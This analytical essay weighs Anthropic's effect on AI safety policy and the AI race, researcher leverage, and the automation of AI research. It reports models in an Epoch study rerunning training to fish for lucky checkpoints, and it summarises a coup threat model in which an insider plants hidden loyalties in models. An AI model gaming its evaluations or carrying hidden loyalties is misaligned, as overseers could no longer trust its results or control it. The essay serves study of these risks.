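Anthropic's clearest influence is on published safety policies. In September 2023 it issued a responsible scaling policy, which listed dangerous abilities to test for and the precautions each would require. One such ability was guiding an unskilled person through work on biological weapons that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. A model with this ability would need better protection against theft and misuse.

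Amodei told the CFR audience that the other companies all followed within a few months, which is partly right. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind the following May, but Meta and xAI took until early 2025. Anthropic was one of several influences on them. The evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic gave its rivals an example to copy and probably made it more embarrassing to have no policy, but some of them would have published one anyway.

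Anthropic also funded research with little commercial use. Amodei said that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had no commercial value for about four years, yet the company funded a team throughout and published its work. Chris Olah, the co-founder who started the field, had already worked on it at Google and OpenAI, so this research did not depend entirely on Anthropic. But he might have had fewer colleagues and less steady support elsewhere.

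Anthropic has also given careful researchers another place to work. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and was continuing similar work at Anthropic within weeks. Without Anthropic, he would have had fewer places to study the largest models, and OpenAI's managers would have had less reason to fear losing people like him.

Some of Anthropic's biggest sacrifices are too recent to have had much influence. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment and related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

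### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic may have hastened the AI race before it sold anything. Amodei says the company held back its first Claude model for about six months in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch quickly. If so, Anthropic's existence brought the race forward despite its restraint, though perhaps only by months, because OpenAI already had the underlying model and would probably have released a chatbot before long.

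The fullest accusation comes from a former employee. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led a team that built software for researchers. He quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for having Anthropic in it. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, which he dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, argues that the company accelerated the race in three ways:

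- It pushed the frontier forward with its own models.
- It helped Chinese labs through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers.
- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Its safety commitments also weakened. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarised the original responsible scaling policy as a commitment to stop building if the models' abilities outran Anthropic's ability to control them. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

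Zarkesh doesn't think his former colleagues are insincere. He praises their altruism, their alignment research and their recent sacrifices, including the delay in pre-training. He thinks Anthropic justifies staying ahead by saying it can't trust anyone else to lead, which gives its staff a reason to go on distrusting competitors. Thinking well of OpenAI would make it harder for them to defend their own part in the race. Their distrust makes an agreement to slow down less likely, and without one they feel they have to keep racing.

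This is a plausible account of how good intentions could lead to a harmful result, but it doesn't show that the distrust is mistaken. Several of Anthropic's founders worked for Altman and left because of what they saw. People who quit also have a reason to believe they were right to go, and IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that Zarkesh's conversations after leaving made him surer of his decision. He doesn't estimate how much sooner anything happened because of Anthropic. Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, and OpenAI and Google would have competed anyway.

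Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to his account of the company's strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement was the core business plan, and that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, however, Amodei announced the six-week delay, which did not depend on any other company doing the same.

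Zarkesh called OpenAI's decision to publish its pre-training losses "a true olive branch". According to IT之家, he complained that Amodei had dismissed the disclosure in a single sentence. Anthropic did reciprocate, with reservations, when Jared Kaplan published its own loss curve. Zarkesh had written that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing AI, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its commercial interest. He urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

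### What a fair comparison would require

Amodei called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. But neither company can serve as a control for the other, because each has changed what the other does. Anthropic's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which depends on several things nobody has observed:

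- whether its founders would have stayed at OpenAI, and whether they would have made it faster, more careful or both;
- whether investors would have put the same money into another rival;
- how much safety research and how many safety policies other organisations would have produced;
- whether more time before powerful AI arrives would make it much safer.

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on these answers. Suppose each month of lost preparation raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points.

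| Assumption | Months by which Anthropic brings powerful AI forward | Added risk | Risk removed by its safety work | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest safety benefit | 9 | 1.8 points | 1 point | +0.8 |
| Large safety benefit | 9 | 1.8 points | 3 points | −1.2 |
| Other rivals would have supplied two-thirds of the competition | 3 | 0.6 points | 1 point | −0.4 |
| They would also have supplied two-thirds of the safety work | 3 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | +0.3 |

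An estimate of Anthropic's effect should exclude both the racing and the safety work that others would have done anyway, just as an estimate of a single researcher's effect should exclude what a replacement would have done. Records from other labs would help, especially any showing that OpenAI moved a launch forward because of Anthropic, or that Google adopted a safety policy because Anthropic had one. For now, there is good evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals' safety policies and reasonable evidence that it increased competition, but not enough to say which mattered more.

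### Organisations founded on other beliefs

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is the closest to Anthropic in its origins. He founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after he left OpenAI in May 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not hurry them. Sutskever's values seem to have been his main motive, since he had risked his position six months before leaving OpenAI by voting to dismiss Altman. He also had a scientific reason, explaining in a 2025 interview that he thought the field needed new ideas more than larger versions of existing models. Money clearly wasn't scarce, as investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product. Within months Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company, so the founders did not all value independence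 equally.

Yann LeCun left Meta mainly because of a scientific disagreement. He had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text instead of learning how the physical world behaves. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work to catch up in language models and put Alexandr Wang, an outsider, in charge. LeCun left at the end of the year and started Advanced Machine Intelligence in Paris to build "world models", which predict what will happen in an environment. His departure closely resembles those in Klepper and Thompson's case studies, in which people often leave after a new boss arrives from elsewhere. Jerry Sanders, for example, founded AMD after clashing with an executive whom Fairchild had hired from Motorola. LeCun also wanted, on principle, to publish openly, but he would probably have left without that motive. He doesn't share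 the fear of catastrophe that motivated Sutskever.

David Silver's reasons for starting Ineffable Intelligence in London were also mainly scientific. In their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton argued that AI trained on human data would soon reach its limits and should learn mostly from its own trial and error. Silver had helped build AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess without studying human games. He had developed this method at DeepMind, so he may have left to gain more control over his research rather than to escape colleagues who disagreed.

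LeCun and Silver each raised about $1 billion within months of leaving. Neither had to give up his scientific beliefs to become richer, so it's hard to tell from the outside how much the money mattered. The investments do show that *k*, the cost of starting a new company, has become very low for a few famous researchers. They may now leave over disagreements they would once have put up with.

Of the four, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero is the best evidence of a founder acting on values, because it is a nonprofit and has no shares that could make him rich. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, roughly 3% of what LeCun's company raised. Bengio wanted to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and he chose this scientific programme because he feared what goal-seeking AI might do. He came from a university institute in Montreal, so LawZero is not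 a spin-off from a frontier lab, and he did not have to give up lab pay to found it. It does give people leaving the labs a new place to go, and Bengio later urged lab staff to consider it.

### The law on leaving for a competitor

A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join or start a rival for a set time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, so OpenAI could not have used one to stop Anthropic's founders. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Each employer would like to keep its own staff, but all of them gain when engineers carry ideas from one company to another, and the law stopped employers from restricting that movement.

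Silicon Valley and Boston differed in many other ways, so Michigan provides a better test of how non-competes affect mobility. In 1985 the state's legislators passed a new competition law that, apparently by accident, repealed its ban on non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan inventors, before and after the change, with inventors in states that still didn't enforce the clauses. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), they found that Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The fall was roughly twice as large for inventors whose skills were very specialised or tied to one company, as many frontier researchers' skills are. However, patent records miss inventors who move and never patent again.

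The United States has no national ban on non-compete clauses. The Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator, tried to introduce one in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. It can still challenge individual employers, but otherwise the rules depend on the state. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban most non-competes, while Florida has allowed clauses of up to four years for some highly paid staff since 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so most of their researchers there can join a competitor as soon as they resign.

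Researchers who leave can't legally take trade secrets with them. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars at Google, downloaded thousands of confidential files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. It is much easier for the law to punish people for copying files than to stop them from using good judgement they acquired at work.

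British law is less favourable to people who want to leave. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly used non-competes to keep some researchers from joining rivals for up to a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director, wrote in 2025 that its staff contacted him every week in despair, asking how to get out of their contracts, and he advised people not to sign them. If leading labs are only a few months apart, much of what a researcher knows can go out of date during a year's wait.

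Noncompete clauses make some exits harder than others. A DeepMind researcher who objects to the company's military work can usually go straight to a university or a government institute, but may have to wait a year before joining or founding a competitor that refuses such work.

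## Researchers' leverage against computing power and automated research

A researcher who leaves for a university or a rival puts pressure on her old lab only if the lab needed her work. Frontier labs spend billions of dollars on chips and now use AI for much of their own research. The better compute and AI can make up for the missing people, the less a walkout would slow a lab.

### A formula for research output

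Economists use a production function to describe how much output a given mix of inputs yields. One with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is useful here because a single number in it measures how easily one input can make up for another. For a lab's research it is

Y = [a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where

- *Y* is research output, such as the rate at which the lab finds better ways to train models;
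- *L* is research labour;
- *K* is the compute available for research;
- *a* is the labour weight, so that with a weight of 0.3, losing 1% of the labour costs about 0.3% of the output;
- *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-conscious lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

*Y*, *L* and *K* all start at 1. If *σ* is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more of one can largely replace the other. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).

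Suppose half the researchers leave, compute stays the same and the labour weight is 0.3. If *σ* is 2, *r* is 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so the bracket comes to 0.3 × 0.71 + 0.7, or 0.91. Squaring that gives 0.83, so output falls by 17%. It falls by 19% if *σ* is 1 and by 23% if *σ* is 0.5.

| Researchers who leave | Labour weight | Fall in output, *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
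| 10% | 0.3 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 37% | 38% | 41% |
| 95% | 0.3 | 41% | 59% | 85% |

The labour weight matters much more than *σ* unless nearly everyone leaves. In a near-total walkout, such as the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023, *σ* matters a great deal. If *σ* is 2, a lab that lost every researcher would keep 49% of its output. This result is plausible only if chips can do research without people, which was far-fetched in 2023 but is now a serious question.

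A lab could also spend the salaries it saves on more compute. If pay takes 30% of its research budget and compute 70%, losing half its researchers frees enough money to buy 21% more compute. With *σ* at 1, output then falls by 7% instead of 19%. Labs can't always get more chips at short notice, so 19% is a better guide to the first few months.

### When the people who leave are not average

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but a lab of 1,000 may depend heavily on ten of them. With *σ* at 1 and a labour weight of 0.3, losing ten average researchers reduces labour by 1% and output by 0.3%. Output falls by 6.5% if the ten who leave supply a fifth of the lab's effective labour.

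The loss can be larger still if those ten decide how the others use the compute. Suppose they do only an average amount of work, but without their judgement a quarter of the lab's compute goes to experiments from which nobody learns anything. Output would then fall by about 18%, almost as much as if half the staff had left. Such people matter more in a lab with more chips, because poor decisions there can waste more compute.

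These figures are invented, and nobody has published a study of what a frontier lab loses when a key researcher leaves. When star scientists died early, their collaborators' output fell and stayed lower, which suggests that some people do matter this much. But a lab loses the researcher's extra output only until someone else learns to choose experiments equally well, and a colleague who has watched the researcher choose them for years may learn quickly.

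### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of *σ* for frontier labs. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI development without more chips, but *σ* also helps show what a lab loses when people leave. They used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

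Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline specification, compute per researcher rose about 2.6% for each 1% rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute, which makes *σ* 2.58.

But models also grew, and each experiment on a larger model takes more compute. A lab that has ten times as much compute and trains models ten times as large can run no more full-scale experiments than before. The second specification therefore replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, and gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and vice versa.

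In the example where half the researchers leave, output falls by 16% under the baseline estimate. With an elasticity of zero, it falls by 50%, provided the lab had no more researchers than its experiments needed.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements rather than substitutes.

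A fall in research effort can also slow progress by a smaller percentage. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress depends on effort raised to a power of at most 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If that power is 0.5, a 19% fall in effort slows progress by 10%.

More recent calculations mostly assume the numbers instead of measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets *σ* at 1 and gives labour and compute equal weight, so losing half the researchers would cut output by 29%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of 0.7 for intellectual work, based on labour's share of R&D spending in general, which would make the fall 38%. That weight is probably too high for frontier labs, which spend far more on chips than ordinary laboratories do on equipment. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch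 AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

Insiders have given some less formal evidence. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips, had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders usually assumed. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with his first claim because researchers need compute to find out which methods work. Kaplan's account suggests that a lab with plenty of chips and poor ideas would fall behind, but it is not evidence of how many people are needed to produce good ideas.

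### How much of the research AI already does

Production functions that include human researchers may soon be out of date. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation, interviewed about 15 employees and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

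In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, it conceded that a factor of two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

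To double the overall pace, AI must multiply research labour by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reasons in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. With equal weights and *σ* at 1, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.
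3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. That agreement is only weak evidence, because people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

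The speed-up is also relevant to the disagreement about *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5 and the labour weight is 0.3, unlimited labour can raise research output by only 43%, because compute is fixed. If *σ* is zero, extra labour adds nothing. A doubling that came mainly from AI labour is too large for either value. So if METR's central estimate is right, labour can replace compute more easily than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, though *σ* could still be 0.5 if the true speed-up is at the low end of METR's range.

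AI is much less able to do research without people to direct it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky results that would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models that apparently remembered the paper did better but still didn't match the human method.

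*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and noted that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress on such tasks is very fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models can now complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

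These findings are consistent if AI greatly speeds up people who know what to look for but can't yet replace their judgement. How long that will last is uncertain, and recent forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The labs also have better models than outsiders can test. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

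### Which staff gain leverage and which lose it

Automation can reduce or increase the harm a walkout does to a lab, depending on whether AI can replace researchers or only make them more productive. Suppose AI has multiplied a lab's research labour by ten, *σ* is 1 and the labour weight is 0.3. If AI workers are interchangeable with human ones, as Whitfill and Wu assume for a future AI, people supply a tenth of the labour. If half of them leave, labour falls by 5% and output by 1.5%. Before automation, the same walkout would have cut output by 19%.

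If AI instead makes each researcher ten times as productive but cannot work without one, losing half the researchers still removes half the labour and 19% of the output. But the tenfold increase in labour has already doubled the lab's output, so the lab loses twice as much research with each departure as it would without AI.

Real labs fall between these cases because AI has taken over some tasks sooner than others. In a text that 53AI republished, Anthropic divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, which means choosing and interpreting experiments. AI has taken over more of the engineering than the research. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI.

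Suppose a project takes 80 days of engineering followed by 20 days of choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI then does the engineering in 8 days without engineers. If half the people who do a task leave, the rest take twice as long.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 100 days | 28 days |
| Half the engineers leave | 180 days | 28 days |
| Half the people who choose experiments leave | 120 days | 48 days |

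Before automation, the engineers could harm the lab more by leaving than the people who choose experiments could. After automation, losing the engineers has no effect, but losing half the people who choose experiments makes the project 71% longer, up from 20% before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a more general model on the same principle. In it, research consists of many complementary tasks, and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. As long as any of those tasks remain, they can delay all the others.

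Economists call a related idea O-ring automation, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one poor step can ruin a product, people put more effort into the steps that machines can't yet do. Import AI expects this to happen in AI research. To find out which steps those are, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. A researcher could start to estimate her leverage by looking up her own tasks.

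A small group with a lot of leverage may not use it. Managers can win over twenty people more easily than a thousand, since giving each person $10 million costs $200 million for twenty people and $10 billion for a thousand. They can also choose the twenty for their loyalty. But Mancur Olson thought that small groups act together more easily, because each member can see that her contribution matters.

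Automation also makes compute more important as a source of labour. A lab can replace a researcher who leaves by running more copies of a model, but those copies need chips that could have been used for experiments or customers. Whoever allocates the chips then decides how much research labour the lab has and what that labour is used for, which used to depend partly on which projects people were willing to join.

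### Leaders who no longer need their staff

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what could happen if AI took over most of the work in governments, armies and companies. They are mainly worried about a small group seizing control of a country, and they count the heads of AI companies among those who might try. Their argument about automated workforces has four steps:

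1. Even a dictator needs many other people to carry out his plans.
2. Some of those people may refuse, leak the plans or work slowly, which limits what he can do.
3. AI workers could be loyal to him alone.
4. So the more work AI does, the weaker this limit becomes.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how the limit can work. Hardliners had the support of the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues also describe a subtler danger, in which an insider trains a hidden loyalty into a model and the model passes it on to later models it helps build.

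Researchers could lose this power even if nobody at their lab is planning a coup. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, so companies have strong incentives to take people out of the process. A chief executive who automates only to keep up with rivals would still end up with AI systems doing the work of researchers who could have resigned over a military contract.

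Staff were never a dependable check, however, as the Manhattan Project and the fight over OpenAI's board showed. An automated workforce would remove staff refusals, whether they protect the public or share prices.

AI workers might also refuse illegal orders. Developers can train a model to do so, and every copy would then refuse without worrying about lost income or waiting for colleagues to act. In principle, this is a stronger check than human conscience. But whoever controls the training can remove the rule, so it restrains a leader only if other people can inspect the model and would notice the change. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend published rules for how AI systems should behave, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most powerful systems.

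Their argument also depends on leaders being able to make AI obey them, which the Hugging Face hack gives reason to doubt. Leaders who can't control their AI workers don't have a loyal workforce, but the public can't rely on those workers to keep the leaders in check either.

Courts, shareholders, regulators and rivals can still restrain a company's leaders from outside, but they depend on information, and much of it comes from staff. If each person who knows a dangerous secret has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a secret that 500 people need to know will almost certainly be exposed. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance of exposure falls to 18%.

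Researchers who expect their leverage to shrink have a reason to ask for commitments that will outlast it. A chief executive's promise is a poor choice, since Google withdrew its pledge on weapons once objectors had fewer other places to work. A company would find it harder to escape a legal duty, or to remove an outside evaluator with a contractual right to publish, once it no longer needed the researchers who had asked for these safeguards.
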